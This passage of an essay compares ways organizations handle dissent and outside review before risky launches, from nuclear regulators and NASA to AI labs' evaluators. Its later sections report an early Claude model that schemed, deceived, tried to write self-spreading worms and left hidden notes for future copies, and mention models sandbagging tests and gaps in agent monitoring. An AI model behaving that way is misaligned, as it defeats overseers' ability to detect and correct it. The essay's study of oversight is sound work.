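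| Factor | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or the public | About half | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | About 40% | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | About a quarter | 11 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4% | 6 |

Organizations had deployed 85% of the systems in the database before abandoning them, often after journalists or advocacy groups had made the harm public. Most of the surveyed projects ended before deployment, when few outsiders knew about them, and ethical concerns contributed to only a quarter of those decisions. Part of the contrast arises because the database consists of incidents people reported for causing harm or controversy. The survey is also very small, and most of its projects were specialized tools rather than general-purpose models like those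 of the large labs.

Survey respondents described five other projects that they thought their organizations should have stopped but didn't. In one, a respondent had warned that the system might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product anyway. Few respondents knew of any formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents because the system had been stopped but then came back or continued elsewhere, as when Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed in Pittsburgh.

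An organization can find cost easier to accept as a reason to stop than an ethical objection, or at least easier to state. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it spread misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest drawing attention to the costs of lawsuits, investigations and public resistance when a system also raises ethical concerns. A tester at a lab could estimate the cost of withdrawing a faulty model after launch, as OpenAI had to do in April 2025. Such an estimate would help most with faults that soon become public and embarrass the lab, and least with a catastrophe that mostly harms people outside it.

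## Appointed skeptics and formal dissent channels

When the people deciding on a release would gain from going ahead, an organization can try to strengthen the case against releasing. It can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, which is most useful when nobody has objected. If someone has already objected and been overruled, the most useful option is a dissent channel, a formal procedure for contesting a decision above one's own manager.

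### Real and appointed dissenters

In the 1980s, management researchers tested two ways of making a group disagree. In devil's advocacy, part of the group draws up a plan and the rest criticizes it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. A laboratory study led by David Schweiger compared both methods with groups that talked until they agreed. Both methods led to better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and structured disagreement again did better than consensus.

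Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments favored devil's advocacy over relying on an unchallenged expert. In a paper on groups that meet in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk credit both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with that advantage.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone playing the part of a dissenter could have the same effect as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant deliberated on a compensation case with other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some groups a third person argued for a high one, using the same arguments whether speaking from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Each participant then listed thoughts about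 the case, so that the researchers could count how many were the participant's own and how many repeated what others had said.

When Nemeth's team first compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, the devil's advocates mostly led people to find more support for what they already believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it mattered what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and others knew nothing about the advocate's opinion. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, the real dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. A real dissenter can stimulate thought even when wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice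 for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

The two lines of research are compatible because they made different comparisons. Schweiger's groups did better with an appointed critic than with no critic, and Nemeth's participants did better with a real critic than with an appointed one. The benefit of real dissent is less clear outside the laboratory. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which pooled data from 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on managers who disagree about strategy had produced no consistent findings. These managers may also be competing for budgets, and they have to keep working together.

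If a tester or skeptic at a lab believes a model is unsafe, the lab should ask that person to make the case, rather than a colleague who thinks the model is fine. If everyone agrees the model is safe, an appointed critic is still better than none.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has had an appointed critic for half a century. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose analysts had assumed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended more competition between analysts. The army set up a small unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely", to challenge its own assessments.

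By 2023 the prevailing belief was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a major war. In the three weeks before October 7, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were papers addressed to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. On October 7, Hamas attacked and killed about 1,200 people.

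The unit had lost much of its standing by then. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that it had shrunk to a handful of staff, and *7 October* (Bar, 2024) adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander. The study of bank risk officers likewise treated low pay and low seniority as signs of weak influence.

A critic who objects to everything also gives the listener little information. Suppose one official assessment in twenty is badly wrong, and the unit writes a rebuttal to every wrong one and to nine in ten of the sound ones. A rebuttal then raises the chance that the assessment is wrong from 5% to only 5.5%. If the unit rebutted just one in ten of the sound ones, the chance would rise to about 34%. Four warnings in three weeks suggest that the unit's head believed them, but readers used to getting contrary papers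 from that office could easily have missed the difference between these warnings and routine rebuttals. An appointed critic should therefore say how strongly they believe the argument.

The episode isn't enough to assess the unit's judgment, because the reports don't include how many of its earlier warnings were false alarms. The word "confrontation" also describes something much smaller than what happened. Still, reinforcing the border for a few weeks would have been a small burden compared with the loss, so even a modest probability of that loss would have justified it.

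### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem, a half-hour exercise in which everyone on a team criticizes a plan before committing to it. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends a few minutes writing down why. The leader then collects one reason from each person in turn until the list is complete, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

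A premortem, in which a leader asks the team to imagine that a project has failed and explain why, is attractive because it makes pointing out problems count as helping. The reasons people give for the imagined failure may be ones they really believe. Someone who has privately doubted the launch for weeks can mention the doubt as an answer to the leader's question, with less risk of being called a troublemaker.

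The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein says a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The study found that people gave more reasons for an outcome they treated as certain, but it did not check whether the reasons were correct. In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins had people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked better. A premortem takes so little effort that a lab could reasonably try one on this evidence, but it shouldn't count the exercise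 as a safety check.

### Contesting a decision at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two procedures that, unlike these methods, require someone to answer an objection. Staff who disagree with a draft document can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion" under detailed rules (NRC, 2023).

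An employee normally begins by talking to a supervisor. If that fails, the employee submits a form describing the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of rejecting the objection, and an alternative. The employee is also asked to name people who could serve on a review panel. A program manager has ten business days to screen the form and may spend another ten trying to settle the matter informally.

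The agency then has ten days to appoint a panel, usually of three experts. One should come from the employee's list, none should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues, which keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. The panel must disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives, and it has 75 days to report.

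The panel's report isn't binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides, and has 30 days to issue a written decision with reasons. The procedure's main weakness is that this person may have approved the document. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but a contractor can't. The process was supposed to take 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal another 77.

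In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 days, now have a target of 11 to 15, and two trials averaged 7.5. Reviewers will work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal duties. The agency will also rank objections by their importance to safety and spend more effort on the serious ones. A federal law, the ADVANCE Act, had required it to look for ways to keep the delay from an objection in proportion to the objection's importance to safety.

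Full-time reviewers are an obvious improvement. Ranking problems is riskier, because people often disagree about how much a problem matters. Managers who had to rank the O-ring problem before Challenger's launch might well have ranked it low, because they had already accepted the erosion on earlier flights. A fair ranking would have to come from someone who had not approved the disputed decision.

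### Who uses it and what they fear

NRC staff rarely use these procedures. They filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, according to the NRC (2014), and the agency decided 24 of them. Nuclear News puts current use of both procedures at about ten cases a year or fewer, among thousands of decisions. The NRC did not count how many objectors won in its 2014 assessment, so the assessment doesn't show how often the process changed a decision.

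Nine of the twelve objectors who still worked at the agency replied to a survey. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. But the survey did not include anyone who had left the agency in frustration.

The staff as a whole was less confident. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a study of reprisals that brings together two decades of surveys. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. In 2015, about a third believed that using either procedure would hurt a career, and about half didn't know. Roughly 15% would not use them, and 82% of that group, or about one employee in eight, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

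It is harder to establish how often reprisals actually happened. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people who had filed non-concurrences got lower performance ratings in the next period, but could not show that filing them was the cause. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, quotes the NRC study's finding that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years.

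Lochbaum, who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, also obtained a page that the NRC had blacked out. It showed that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of objectors had felt some negative consequence. But every figure for that year was 0% or 100%, so "everyone" may have been one person. Lochbaum's stronger argument uses the NRC's own definition of a "chilled" workplace, which requires only that several people believe objecting will bring reprisal. The survey of all staff meets that definition. The NRC's study concluded only that there was room for improvement.

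### Dissent at NASA and the State Department

NASA's dissent procedure gives someone who disagrees with a decision three choices: agree after all, disagree but support the decision, or ask for a formal review. In a review, the two sides write a joint document stating the facts they accept, their positions and their recommendations. They present it together to the next level of management, and the objector can keep appealing up to NASA's administrator. The joint document would have made it hard for Mulloy to leave the O-rings out of his call to Aldrich on the night before Challenger's launch. But the rules set no fixed deadline. They also depend on somebody asking for the review, and nobody from Thiokol spoke up when Reinartz invited objections.

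The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, lets diplomats send objections to a policy to the secretary of state and other senior officials, and its rules forbid reprisals. The department's Policy Planning Staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally replies in full within 30 to 60. Unlike the NRC's procedure, this separates the reply from the office that runs the policy.

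Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and the best-known ones did not reverse a policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for strikes on the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said that they could "get with the program" or leave. His public response, made outside the channel's procedure, discouraged future objectors more than a rule against reprisals could reassure them.

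In July 2021, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul sent a dissent message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left on August 31, and asking for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken received the message, and flights for Afghan allies began at the end of July. The US government was already planning those flights, so the message's effect is uncertain. Kabul fell on August 15. The dissenters were closer to the truth than official policy, but they too expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did.

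### Starliner and Artemis II

A formal right to object can coexist with leaders who don't want to hear objections. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last little more than a week. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the crew could safely return in it, and in August NASA decided the astronauts should wait for a SpaceX capsule. Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official, told reporters that "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before running into a problem, The Space Review reported. Starliner landed safely without the astronauts on September 7, and they came home the following March.

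The cautious side therefore won the argument about the return. But the investigation that NASA released in February 2026 found serious faults in how the program had treated dissent. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* lists selective sharing of data, confusion about who had the authority to decide, and leaders at NASA and Boeing whom staff saw as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent. According to The Space Review, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that witnesses routinely believed the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". One worker recalled yelling in meetings about the crew's return, KQ2 reports.

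Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied the Columbia decisions, saw many of the same obstacles to dissent in the Starliner report. Unclear authority is especially damaging to a procedure like NASA's, because objectors have to know which level to appeal to next.

The empty capsule's safe landing is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary, because even with an unacceptable 1 in 50 chance of losing a crew on the way down, the capsule would have landed safely 98% of the time. The investigators' findings about the hardware are better evidence. The propulsion system lacked the backups that NASA required for the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit, and nobody had noticed until preparations for the crewed flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap,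 its most serious category, and promised changes in leadership. NASA concluded that hardware failures, gaps in testing, bad leadership and cultural problems had together created risks inconsistent with its safety standards.

The Artemis II dispute had the opposite outcome. When an uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, its heat shield had lost far more charred material than expected. NASA decided to keep the same design for the first crewed flight but change the path of re-entry. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, engineers said a more gradual descent would avoid the heating that had caused the damage, though some char would still come off. A source in Scientific American said NASA knew how to make a different heat shield, but that switching would have delayed the mission further.

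Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, thought the flight was unsafe. Isaacman gave him a more open hearing than Boisjoly or Rocha ever got. On January 8, 2026, Isaacman had NASA's engineers and the head of an independent review meet with Camarda, former astronaut Danny Olivas, and other outside experts. He also invited two reporters, one of whom described the meeting in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*.

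NASA had considered the objection and explained why it disagreed, but the meeting gave the objectors no chance to change the outcome. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that Camarda was not allowed to present his case. In the reporter's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman had likewise accepted the plan before the discussion began, after reviewing the data with NASA's engineers, and hoped the meeting would ease the critics' concerns. What NASA's team said near the end did partly reassure Behind the Black's writer, who opposed flying a crew.

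The crew launched on April 1 and returned safely on April 10. As with the shuttle launch that Griffin approved in 2006, a safe return alone is weak evidence of who was right. The condition of the heat shield is stronger evidence because NASA had predicted it. If the engineers had misunderstood the cause of the earlier damage, the new path might not have reduced it. NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost much less char, in smaller pieces, which matched its ground tests. The agency planned to take samples and X-ray the interior over the summer. The early results support the engineers' explanation, but they don't show that the remaining uncertainty was small enough to justify flying a crew on the new path before testing it without one.

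### What AI labs offer

AI labs have procedures for reporting rule violations, which is different from arguing that a release is a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company is carrying it out, and commits the company to investigating. It doesn't say who must reply to an employee who thinks the Safety Advisory Group has misjudged a model, or by when. Anthropic's 2024 policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must tell the board about substantial cases. A complaint about that officer, who also helped decide on releases, can go directly to a board member. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names no route for contesting a decision.

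California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than the labs' own frameworks. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many testers but leaves out most skeptics. The warning must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, so a tester who found GPT-4o too flattering could not have used the channel.

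| Procedure | Who answers | By when | Who else hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing opinion | Head of the responsible office | 11–21 business days (2026 target) | Executive director or commissioners on appeal |
| NASA dissent | Each higher level in turn | No fixed deadline | Administrator, if the objector keeps appealing |
| State Department | Policy Planning Staff | 30–60 working days | Secretary of state |
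| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Board, for substantial cases |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Monthly updates | Officers and directors every quarter |

These timetables are too slow for the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. An employee who objected on the day of the announcement might not have received a first monthly update until after the launch, and the directors might not have seen the objection for weeks after that. Under the NRC's old timetable, the answer would have been due in mid-February 2027.

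A lab could instead copy the NRC's non-concurrence process, which lets staff object while a document is still a draft. An employee who objected to a release would describe the danger and the evidence in writing, and someone outside the product team would have to reply in writing before the launch. If they still disagreed, both documents would go to the board. With a target like the 7.5 days in the NRC's trials, this need not delay many releases. Under this rule, the OpenAI executives who told two employees that the tests had to move quickly would have had to write that reason down, and the directors could have read it before the models came out.

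## Hiring outside testers and reviewers

A dissent channel leaves the judgment with the organization's own employees. A lab can also bring in an outside evaluator, a separate organization that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Outsiders' pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. Outside evaluators usually sign a contract and see a model before its release, unlike the independent researchers who send in flaw reports.

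Outside testers may also use different methods, which can matter as much as their independence. Suppose a lab's own tests miss 20% of serious faults. If an outside team's tests are unrelated to the lab's and miss half of all serious faults, 10% get past both. If the outside team reruns the lab's tests, 20% still get through.

Outside testers still depend on the lab for access to the model, time to test it, permission to publish, and often money. The best evidence of how such dependence can affect a report comes from factories.

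### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

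*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

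Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, whose auditors weren't expecting it. This let them compare the pollution auditors reported with what the plants actually released.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old rules, a passing report was weak evidence of compliance. Assuming auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, about 66% of the readings they passed were actually within it, compared with 56% of all readings. Under the new rules, about 92% of passed readings were within the limit.

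Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors placed 39% of readings just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there. Under the old rules, auditors had placed 73% there, while back-checks found 19%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

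Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

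The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

### From factories to AI labs

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same saved version of a model, which, unlike a factory, doesn't change between visits. An evaluator who misreported ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. Labs could also pay into a common fund that chooses evaluators and sets their fees in advance.

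Random assignment would be harder with AI models because few organizations can test a leading model for deception or for help with biological weapons, whereas forty-two audit firms worked in the study's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Pollution can also be measured in standard units and compared with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A mismatch between their findings would therefore be weaker evidence of a false report.

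The Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. A similar reform at AI labs might therefore have less false reporting to remove. It might also change the labs' behavior less. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off, but a lab can often release a model despite an accurate and damning report.

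### What OpenAI's outside testers agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's account of its work with outside testers. Some outside organizations run their own tests for abilities such as hacking. Specialists work through biological scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. Other reviewers check OpenAI's methods when an experiment is too large for them to repeat. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

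OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract, as Gujarat's auditors had reason to do.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give it considerable control over what evaluators can say. An evaluator must get written approval before publishing. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and "unreleased" covers any version that the public doesn't have on the day the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in an early version and OpenAI releases only a later one, the evaluator still needs permission to describe the fault. Under another excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract's terms are confidential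 too, so an evaluator whose contract allowed three days of testing might need permission to reveal that. The excerpts set no minimum notice before a launch and no minimum testing time.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It has approved reports by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities and risks, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Those approvals show that the review clause doesn't stop every tester from publishing, but the public normally wouldn't learn of a refusal.

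A right to publish is of limited use if the testing is thin. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well on the tasks for METR to establish that limit. METR relied instead on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR needed harder tasks, so more days with the same ones would have helped little.

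### Findings that led to changes

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading worms and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the model's system card that May. The company said that the early version had been too willing to obey harmful instructions, that Apollo's test scenarios were artificial, and that the problem had since been largely corrected.

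Anthropic released a later version, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But it had found the same willingness to obey harmful instructions in its own testing, and might have fixed the problem without Apollo. Its evidence that the final model behaved about as well as other models on the market came from its own, less formal versions of such tests. A second round of testing by Apollo would have been better evidence, since the company that wants to launch a model shouldn't be the only one to confirm that the problem is fixed.

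The UK government's AI Security Institute had a clearer effect on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Starting in May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop the agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it details of those safeguards and versions of the models without some of them. In September, OpenAI said the institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and that the company had responded by changing its software, enforcing its policies differently and retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

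These reports were useful in the same way as Hager's instructions for reproducing Malfunction 54. OpenAI could repeat an attack, change something and try again. The fixes were also minor compared with cancelling a launch. Under the earlier rule for delay, when *C* is close to zero, almost any *p* is enough to justify a fix, so the builders and the testers don't have to agree on how dangerous a fault is.

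Outsiders have changed OpenAI's methods as well. Before releasing its open-weight model in 2025, the company trained copies of it to be dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can judge its response. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR's testing more recently found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. It adds that OpenAI told METR it had fixed the gaps affecting the safeguards in use, but that METR has not checked this claim.

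OpenAI's 2025 account says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples don't include any release that the company delayed or withheld because of one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of them. The reviews have changed the reports. Both organizations revised their documents several times during the first exercise, which ended with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic sent a new version on March 3, 2026, which METR (2026) also reviewed. That May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion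 about automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

Better arguments are useful, but Opus 4.6 was already on the market. METR based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a disaster. As with the shuttle's flights without a disaster, this is reasonable evidence against common dangers but weak evidence against rare ones.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to July 15. It raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The company argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

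In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

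When outside reviewers agree that a model is safe, their reason matters more than the agreement. If the model is safe because its abilities are limited, the next one may not be. There is more reason to expect safety to last when it comes from the developers' ability to detect and contain bad behavior.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples left out of the public one. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report was therefore too reassuring, and people who also read METR's review learned that something was missing but not what it was. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

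The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own. They examined one section, while The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in another. Their review appeared more than three months after July 15, too late to affect the release of the models it covered. Anthropic postponed training its next model in November, but it cited safety and security concerns too general to show whether METR's criticism contributed.

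METR got much more access for its next two publications. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to determine when extra caution begins, so a dispute about whether a model has crossed it is serious even when both sides think the present danger is low.

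The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

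### Secrecy, security and goodwill

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is fair, though it is also convenient for Anthropic. Publishing the details of a way to speed up AI research might increase the danger that the evaluator is studying. The public needs those details less than it needs to know whether they would change the conclusion.

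METR has negotiated terms that partly meet this need. In early 2026 it assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

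| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | Early model versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Refuse approval |
| METR's four-company assessment (early 2026) | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence |
| METR's misalignment review (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto |
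| METR's automated-research assessment (November 2026) | Internal risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

A lab can also object that every outsider with access might leak secrets or lose a laptop. Labs take this risk seriously, and researchers have lost their jobs over contacts with an evaluator. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules are sensible, but we can't tell from a published policy how well people follow it. Evaluators can also work on the lab's own equipment. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬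 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

This closeness strengthens the third objection. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research center that hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR states on its website that donations fund its work, so it doesn't depend on fees as the Gujarat auditors did. But it could do little without the access and free model use that labs supply.

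Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government. METR is still useful, and has published criticism that Anthropic must have disliked. But it accepted Anthropic's overall estimate of the misalignment risk for Opus 4.6 and again in October. It might have done so because the estimates were right or because it was reluctant to upset Anthropic. A second evaluator, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could help determine which by reviewing the same evidence. Labs could also promise evaluators access for a fixed term and explain publicly if they ended it early.

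### Compulsory audits in Illinois

A law can make outside review less dependent on developers' goodwill. In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require large developers of frontier AI to have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that dismisses a critical auditor will then have to find another one.

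But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and factories shopped for lenient auditors. If AI developers can choose their auditors, negotiate the fees and replace anyone they dislike, auditors will have a similar incentive to be lenient. Illinois could reduce this risk by having someone other than the developers assign the auditors, or by paying a second team to repeat a sample of the audits.

An annual audit is also too infrequent to serve as a release gate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months. An annual auditor would do better to check the lab's record of planned releases against the lab's own rules.

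## Protecting people who warn

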